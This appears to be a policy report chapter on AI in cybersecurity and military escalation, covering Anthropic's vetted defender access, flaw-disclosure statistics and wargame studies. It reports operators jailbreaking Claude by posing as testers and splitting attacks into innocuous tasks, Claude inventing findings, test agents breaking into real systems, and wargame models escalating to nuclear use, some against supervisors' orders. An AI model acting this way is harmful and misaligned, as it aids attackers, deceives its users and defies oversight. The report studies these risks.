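The first step is vetting. In April Anthropic chose its partners itself, but since October defenders have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The lowest level, for analysing flaws and responding to attacks, is open to regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The middle level is for organisations that test networks by breaking into them with the owner's permission. The highest is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together.

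Anthropic tested the access levels on a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Its public model refused at the first prompt every time, and the lowest access level blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The middle level blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34 of 50, as often as it did with no safeguards. The middle level still blocks some acts, such as deploying ransomware, but a criminal who got through the vetting would be able to use most of the model's capabilities. Anthropic therefore also monitors how approved users behave.

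Next, defenders use the model to scan their code. It reads a program, looks for mistakes and tries to build a working exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Scans also produce false alarms and trivial bugs, so someone has to check the results. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws it finds in open-source software, judge how serious each one is, and write a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

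Defenders who find a flaw then report it privately to the maintainers. The UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities sets no deadline for the patch. Anthropic has allowed 90 days, but starting in January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing the technical details so that users have time to install the patch.

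The last step is wider release. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards for such a release. Nine weeks is less than the 90 days Anthropic gave maintainers to fix a flaw, so the safeguards had to preserve the defenders' head start. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. In October, Anthropic's public models still blocked most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

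### What the defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. A later survey of partners put the total at 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, 33,000 of them serious. But only some partners answered, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

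Even a company as rich as Microsoft struggled to fix the flaws fast enough, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026).

The record for open-source software is more complete. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
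| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

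The table does not show a second backlog, made up of confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, so it had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed. Others had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic concedes that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a spy. Anthropic publishes only a digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that the company did not change its account.

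The sharpest outside critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in the public list that accompanies the dashboard. Nearly 12,000 findings had arrived since September, but only 15 fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and judged it partly sound and partly a misreading. He notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly patch what they find in their own products.

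Garrity also questions the quality of the findings. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans because it could not check everything itself. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from this service, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed a far higher share of findings, 94%, but curl is only one project and its maintainers may apply a stricter standard.

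Independent data do suggest that something changed. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

It is harder to tell whether the scheme prevented attacks. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But defenders may have patched the flaws in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare flaws that defenders found early with similar flaws that they did not.

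### Who should choose the defenders

The launch partners were all American organisations, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and offered up to $100 million in free use. Others spent the next two months lobbying for access, Axios reports. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

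OpenAI also vets researchers and organisations, and gave approved ones a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Axios calls the two companies "kingmakers" because security firms now compete partly through their access to models. A developer can change who wins that competition by favouring its largest customers or excluding a rival's customers.

Organisations outside the scheme also complained that partners could not freely share what they learned. In May, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy amid such pressure. The correction was important because a small water company without the model depends on warnings from those who have it.

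Leaving the choice to a government has its own problems. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by cutting off every customer. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details.

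About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let trusted defenders use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The episode showed that Washington could take away a foreign hospital's or power company's best security scanner in an evening, without warning or any right of appeal.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they follow a clear and fair legal process. It has also suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over the work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and rank applicants by how many people their software protects. It would still need developers' technical knowledge, and it could not give anyone access to a model that the developer or its government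 withheld.

The best order of access also depends on what the defenders lack. Brevia's hospitals could do little with a list of flaws in software that only the manufacturer can repair, so the manufacturer should have the model first. The hospitals need patches they can install safely and money for staff to install them. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction, giving $4 million to open-source security groups in April and announcing a $35 million fund in August, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

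### The December cryptography findings

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder case, a flaw in mathematics that many programs share. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a browser check that a bank's website is genuine.

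OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about their cryptography findings first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Both companies consider the findings no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) also concludes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

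The fix is to replace the algorithms. The US standards body NIST has already published post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The new weaknesses do not affect these standards because they rest on different mathematics. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to switch faster. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Everyone can adopt the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones, so the companies could warn people without helping attackers much.

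According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, asked the companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request had a sensible purpose, since every new attack method has to be kept secret while most of the internet still uses the old algorithms. The joint statement did not announce a pause, but it did announce tighter limits on access to the findings and stronger safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks.

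Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The December findings support her argument, because two companies separately made such discoveries within months. Pausing research at both companies would not have stopped a third laboratory elsewhere, and defenders would have learned of the danger later.

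Telling one government first is harder to defend, because the NSA's codebreakers could in principle use a weakness before other countries know it exists. The US government limited that advantage by calling publicly for the switch, and it briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Governments that were not briefed had to take the warning on trust.

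### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot vet users once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it can make the model worse at hacking before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The removal therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the 57.5-point increase that would otherwise have occurred. General skill in programming and reasoning probably accounts for much of the remaining increase, and a developer cannot remove that skill without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing material back in.

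Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A high score on one test does not prove that the two models are equally dangerous, but it suggests that defenders should expect a head start of months.

American politicians have focused instead on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were coming to depend on these models. The chairs want to bar them from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These measures might protect a power company from a hidden defect in its own AI, but they would not stop Arden from downloading the same model to attack the company. Stronger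 American open models would also give Arden more to choose from.

Open models also help defenders who were not selected for early access. A small Brevian utility could scan its own code with Kimi today, without applying to a company in San Francisco or worrying about an export order. Early access and open models can therefore complement each other if the makers of the most important software finish patching before open models catch up.

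### Whether early access can become an international norm

Governments are unlikely to agree that developers must share their strongest models with foreign defenders. A model that finds flaws in a power grid's software would help Arden's intelligence service as much as its electricity company, and Brevia could not tell from outside which of them was using it. American law may also forbid such sharing, as the June order did for a time.

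A norm on sharing the results would be less demanding. States could expect developers to scan widely used software before releasing a model with strong hacking skills, to report serious flaws to whoever can fix them in any country, and to publish how many they reported and how many remain unpatched. Arden would get the patches without access to the model. China has proposed a UN norm on safeguards for the most advanced models, which could be a starting point for discussion.

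The hardest part to settle would be the order in which developers tell people. In December, two American companies told their own government first, and it then chose which allies to brief. If Arden's developers did the same after finding a flaw in Brevia's grid software, Arden's intelligence service would know about it before Brevia's engineers.

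## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Giving defenders early access to the strongest models is based on the assumption that they can get ahead of attackers and stay there. If AI gives attackers a lasting advantage, Brevia has more reason to try to restrain Arden through agreements or threats. A temporary advantage for attackers strengthens the case for resilience, because Brevia mainly has to limit the damage until its defenders have fixed old flaws and learned to use the same tools.

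AI could make attacks easier and still help defenders more, if it made prevention easier by a larger proportion. Which side benefits more may also differ between systems, since a browser that updates itself overnight is much easier to protect than a water pump with twenty-year-old controls.

### Attacks that Anthropic caught

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of attacks run by AI, because it can examine what its users asked Claude to do. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

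The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise more than twenty attacks at once.

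Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. But AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it helped the attackers, because we can't tell from it how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have entered without AI.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. These errors and the low success rate are less reassuring if attempts are cheap. Suppose a group breaks into four of 30 targets, and AI then lets it attack 300 for the same money. Even if its success rate halves, it will break into 20.

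Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, though it only scanned or planned to attack some of them. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote any that had been detected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones. If agents can rebuild the tools, defenders gain much less time.

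In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, belonging to more than 40 organisations that used a shared cloud service. The theft took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. But the criminals had first broken into a software supplier that served many companies, so the number of victims partly reflects how many businesses depended on that supplier.

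None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company credits its safeguards for this, which probably helped, but the cases also show that attackers can do a great deal with weaker models.

Guru and colleagues, whose study of 832 banned accounts found that most users sought help with building tools, also tried to measure change over time. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also doesn't show whether an account's attacks worked.

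### What one company cannot see

Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it cannot observe attacks that use only open-weight models. CPO Magazine reports that a lone hacker in China breached about 100 organisations with a program called Cairn, which coordinated Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic could have observed at most Claude's part in these attacks.

Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it describes those in its 2026 report as notable and novel, not typical. Guru and colleagues likewise used only the 832 accounts with enough detail to classify. Choosing striking cases makes AI attacks look more capable than they usually are, while missing attacks that use other companies' models makes them look rarer. Nobody can tell from Anthropic's data which error is larger. The company also sells AI to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in persuading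 them they need it.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic has no comparison group. To measure how much AI favors attackers, researchers would need data on similar attackers working without AI and on how often defenders stopped each group. Anthropic's records describe attackers' actions but rarely defenders'.

Sceptics had good reasons for doubt in 2025. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, pointed to passwords Claude had invented and to a Google paper that found existing tools were not very successful and were still being tested. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype in the past" about ever greater catastrophes. He worried more that powerful tools were becoming accessible to new attackers. As late as September 2026, The Record reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had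 observed a comparable rise in attacks.

### What governments reported in late 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with ready-made programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Security testers had built such programs to look for weaknesses in systems with the owner's permission.

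The agency found that these programs searched more thoroughly than people and learned immediately from failures. But Martin reports that it had not seen them exploit any new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly every attack. The programs also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity that defenders who are watching can easily detect, although future versions may be less conspicuous. The NCSC had earlier forecast that the most important change in the period to 2027 would come from AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and exploits. In the attacks it saw that autumn, AI mostly helped attackers exploit old weaknesses faster.

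The most common of the programs was ARTEX, which its developers released as an open-source testing tool in July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing it within weeks. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a count of its control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427 by late November, and nine-tenths of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the count still suggests that removing a tool from its main website does little to limit its use once people have copies.

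On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. It did not name the attackers or their victims (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, without giving a figure. The FBI saw a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). People still chose the targets and supervised the agents.

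Japan has published better numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose from about ten in September to more than fifty in October.

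It is unclear how much of that jump AI caused. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI. A single attack on a cloud provider can also affect many companies, so reports may have grown much faster than attacks. However, the figures may undercount breaches because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

A rise in attacks alone proves little about whether AI favours attackers. In Britain, the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. This increase came before the autumn 2026 wave, and the agency did not link it mainly to AI. It attributed the increase to growing dependence on digital systems and to more ransomware, as TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces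 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports.

British, American and Japanese authorities reported a rise in attacks at about the same time, and two of them had direct evidence that the attackers used AI tools. AI probably increased the number of attacks in autumn 2026. It is harder to say whether it increased serious damage by as much, because none of these authorities published a measure of harm that separates attacks with AI from attacks without it.

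Some AI attacks have no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, and Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. Deterrence does little against such accidents, though an incident hotline can help afterwards. Defences that stop criminals from using exposed passwords also stop AI agents that do so by accident.

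### Patching against the clock

Suppose 10,000 computers in Brevia run the same program. Its manufacturer announces a flaw and releases a patch on day 0. Every 30 days, owners patch half of the computers that are still open to attack, so 5,000 remain open on day 30 and 2,500 on day 60. The number still open on day *t* is

10,000 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life, the time it takes to patch half of the remaining computers. An attacker can study the patch to work out what it repairs, and then write an exploit. The table shows how many computers the exploit finds open in this invented example, depending on when it is ready and how fast owners patch.

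| Exploit ready | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | About 6,300 open | About 625 open |
| Day 1 | About 9,770 open | About 8,710 open |

If the attacker needs 20 days to produce an exploit, patching six times faster protects about nine-tenths of the computers that would otherwise have been open. If AI produces the exploit in one day, the same improvement protects only about one-ninth, so most of Brevia's computers are still exposed.

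The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so if AI lets attackers develop exploits 20 times faster, owners must patch 20 times faster to be as safe as before. To have only 625 computers open on day 1, Brevia would need a half-life of six hours. Browsers and phones that update themselves might manage that. A hospital that has to test each patch on its scanners could not, and the oldest industrial equipment may never get a patch. If the attacker finds the flaw before the manufacturer does, all 10,000 computers are open, however quickly their owners install patches.

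Fast patching still helps against an attacker who needs time to get through a long list of targets. With a five-day half-life, about 2,180 computers are still vulnerable on day 11, compared with about 7,760 with a 30-day half-life. Human hackers who could attack only a few computers a day would lose most of their targets before reaching them. AI agents weaken this protection too, because an attacker can run many copies at once.

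Brevia therefore also needs defences that work before a patch exists. If half of the computers can't be reached from the internet, a day-1 exploit with a five-day half-life directly threatens about 4,350 computers instead of 8,710. Segmentation and offline backups then reduce the damage. Limited model releases can help manufacturers find flaws before attackers do.

### Why defenders find AI harder to use

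Dave Chismon makes the most careful case that AI favours attackers, in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He argues that an attacker's agent can usually detect whether it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware sends back a signal. It can therefore try thousands of variations and keep what works. A defender's agent often lacks this feedback. If nothing happens after it changes a firewall rule, it may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

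Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker loses little when an exploit fails, but a bad firewall rule can cut off a business's customers. So someone has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. Chismon, quoted by Martin, concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

His argument applies better to defending a live network than to improving software. An AI system that reviews code gets nearly as clear a signal as an attacker's agent does, since it can run an exploit in a laboratory, patch the program and check that the exploit no longer works. Failed patches do no harm there. The manufacturer can also see the source code, which most outside attackers lack unless the program is open source. One good patch can protect every customer who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each customer's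 systems separately.

AI can also help remove whole classes of flaws by rewriting old programs in safer languages. Many serious vulnerabilities come from older programming languages, such as C, which let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Rewriting an old program used to take years of skilled work, and AI could greatly reduce that work. The new version would still need thorough testing, because even a small change in its behaviour could disrupt the equipment it controls, such as a pump, just as an attack could.

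*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, lists better threat detection as another gain. An AI system can read far more network records than a security team could, and current attack programs leave plenty of traces for it to find. But false alarms multiply at this scale. If a hospital network handles a million log-ins a day and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. An analyst could check that many, but letting the system lock out flagged users automatically would be dangerous because it could shut out nurses.

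The FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically, because waiting for a person may take too long. Organisations can heed both this and Chismon's caution if they choose carefully what to automate. The NCSC suggests judging an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one office laptop for ten minutes scores well on all five, but shutting down the network that carries a hospital's patient records does not, even during an attack.

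These tools also create political risks. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that adequate defence will come to require AI flaw-finding, but that Britain could become dependent on the few foreign firms that provide the best tools. The US order that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June showed how suddenly access can end.

### The cost of hurried patches

Defenders have less time to test patches when they release them faster. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts warned that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that patching could cause "short-term disruption".

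Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical failures that month. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The race to fix flaws that AI has found probably contributed to some of these failures, but it would be wrong to attribute all of them to AI.

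Brevia's owners can limit the damage from a faulty patch by installing it in stages. Suppose a hurried patch breaks one computer in 200. If all 10,000 owners install it at once, about 50 computers fail together. If 500 install it first, two or three computers will probably fail and reveal the fault. But waiting a day for the results leaves the other 9,500 open to a day-1 exploit. The owners might immediately patch the computers that face the internet and patch the rest later.

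For now, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders wherever defenders are slow, as they are in many organisations and with most of the world's old industrial equipment. For actively maintained software, the evidence fits a temporary advantage better than a permanent one, because attackers still rely mostly on known weaknesses and defenders can use AI to remove them. This favours spending on basic security and resilience now. For equipment that nobody can patch, the advantage may last as long as the equipment does, so Brevia has good reason to disconnect what it can and to seek restraint from Arden over attacks on the rest.

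### What would settle the question

Governments could collect most of the missing evidence without much technical difficulty. For every serious flaw, they could record when the patch came out, when the first working exploit appeared and when owners had patched half of the exposed systems. If exploits keep appearing sooner while patching does not speed up, defenders are losing ground. The records should separate types of equipment, because an average would hide the difference between browsers and water pumps.

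Victims could report attacks on a common form that separates confirmed from suspected AI use. Traces of a known attack program would count as confirmation, but speed alone would not, since ordinary software is fast too. The form should record the harm, such as days without service, and an attack on one cloud provider should count as one attack with many victims. Authorities would also need figures on failed attempts, because a tenfold rise in attacks matters less if defenders stop nearly all of them.

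Researchers could measure the balance more directly by building identical networks and giving AI to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither. Suppose attackers succeed in 20 of 100 attempts when neither side has AI. If they succeed in 30 when both sides have it, AI helps attackers on balance, and if they succeed in 10, it helps defenders. Even if attackers succeed in 60 attempts when only they have AI, that would not settle the question, because it leaves out how much AI helps defenders.

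These measurements would not show how long an advantage will last. To find out, researchers could scan the same programs with each new generation of models, fixing every flaw before the next scan. If each generation finds fewer serious flaws, and models from different developers mostly find the same ones, then defenders can fix most of the flaws attackers could find, and the attackers' advantage should shrink. But defenders will have to repeat the work with each release if every new model finds as many flaws as the last.

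## Does military AI make escalation more likely?

AI may help Arden cut Brevia's power, but whether a war follows depends on how Brevia's army reacts. Military AI could make that reaction more dangerous in four ways. It could speed up decisions until diplomats cannot keep up. Officers could accept wrong or biased advice from it. Opposing automated systems could react to each other and escalate. And a government could come to fear that an enemy's AI will find its nuclear weapons or blind its warning systems. Researchers have run experiments on how people use AI advice and, less directly, on decisions under deadlines and on opposing systems. The nuclear risk is supported mostly by argument, because the relevant facts are secret.

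### Four routes to escalation

AI can speed up military planning enough to remove a delay that gave diplomacy time to work. Suppose drones from one country, Arden, cross the border into another, Brevia. Brevia's foreign minister needs two hours to get an explanation from Arden. When Brevia's staff needed six hours to choose targets for a reply, the explanation would arrive before the bombers were ready. If AI produces the target list in ten minutes, Brevia can still wait for the explanation, but the minister has to persuade the generals to do so.

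People can make deadly mistakes by trusting an automated system when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to the habit of relying on automatic settings. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

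The conditions for a "flash war" between automatic systems may not show up in tests. One country's air-defence radars might lock onto any drone within five kilometres, while another's drones treat a radar lock as an attack. Each army could test its own system for years without discovering the problem. Nobody can pause both armies the way a stock exchange pauses trading when automated selling gets out of control.

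AI can make nuclear escalation more likely by making a country fear that its weapons would not survive a first strike. A country deters a nuclear attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive one, often by hiding them on trucks or submarines. Suppose Arden has 20 mobile launchers, and Brevia's AI can locate each of them with a probability of 90%. If the chances are independent, Brevia has only a 12% chance of finding all 20. At 99% per launcher, the chance rises to 82%. That improvement would make a first strike much more tempting, and Arden cannot check how good Brevia's AI is. It may assume the worst and plan to launch at the first warning. If a cyberattack then disabled its warning satellites, Arden might mistake that for the start of a strike.

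### Language models as national leaders

Much of the experimental evidence comes from wargames, exercises in which players act as leaders in an invented crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played all the roles. In each game, eight AI agents running on the same model each led an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack).

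All five models escalated at first, even in the calm scenario, and all built up their armed forces. The escalation score counted a nuclear strike as 60 points and a peaceful gesture as minus 2, and GPT-3.5's average in the calm scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and note that different instructions could have made the agents safer or more dangerous.

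Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people, which that experiment had not done. They put 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

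GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. Their simulated discussions were the least realistic part. The players agreed with each other in what the researchers call "farcical harmony", whereas one stubborn minister can change a real cabinet's decision. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

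Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most elaborate of these games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed superpowers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Occasionally an accident in the game made an action more violent than the player had chosen, and the opponent never learned that it was accidental.

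At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident escalated to full strategic war. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions. When a model threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

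GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is some evidence that time limits are dangerous, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The deadlines limited the number of turns, so they tested how the model behaved when defeat was near rather than when it had to decide quickly.

The games also support the worry about opposing systems. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of all-out nuclear war within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An army that tested its model only against a copy of the same model would learn little about how it would behave against another country's model.

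However, Payne's rules encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes also wore down both sides' forces, but escalating was still a sensible way to try to win. The 95% figure therefore reflects the game's rules as well as the models.

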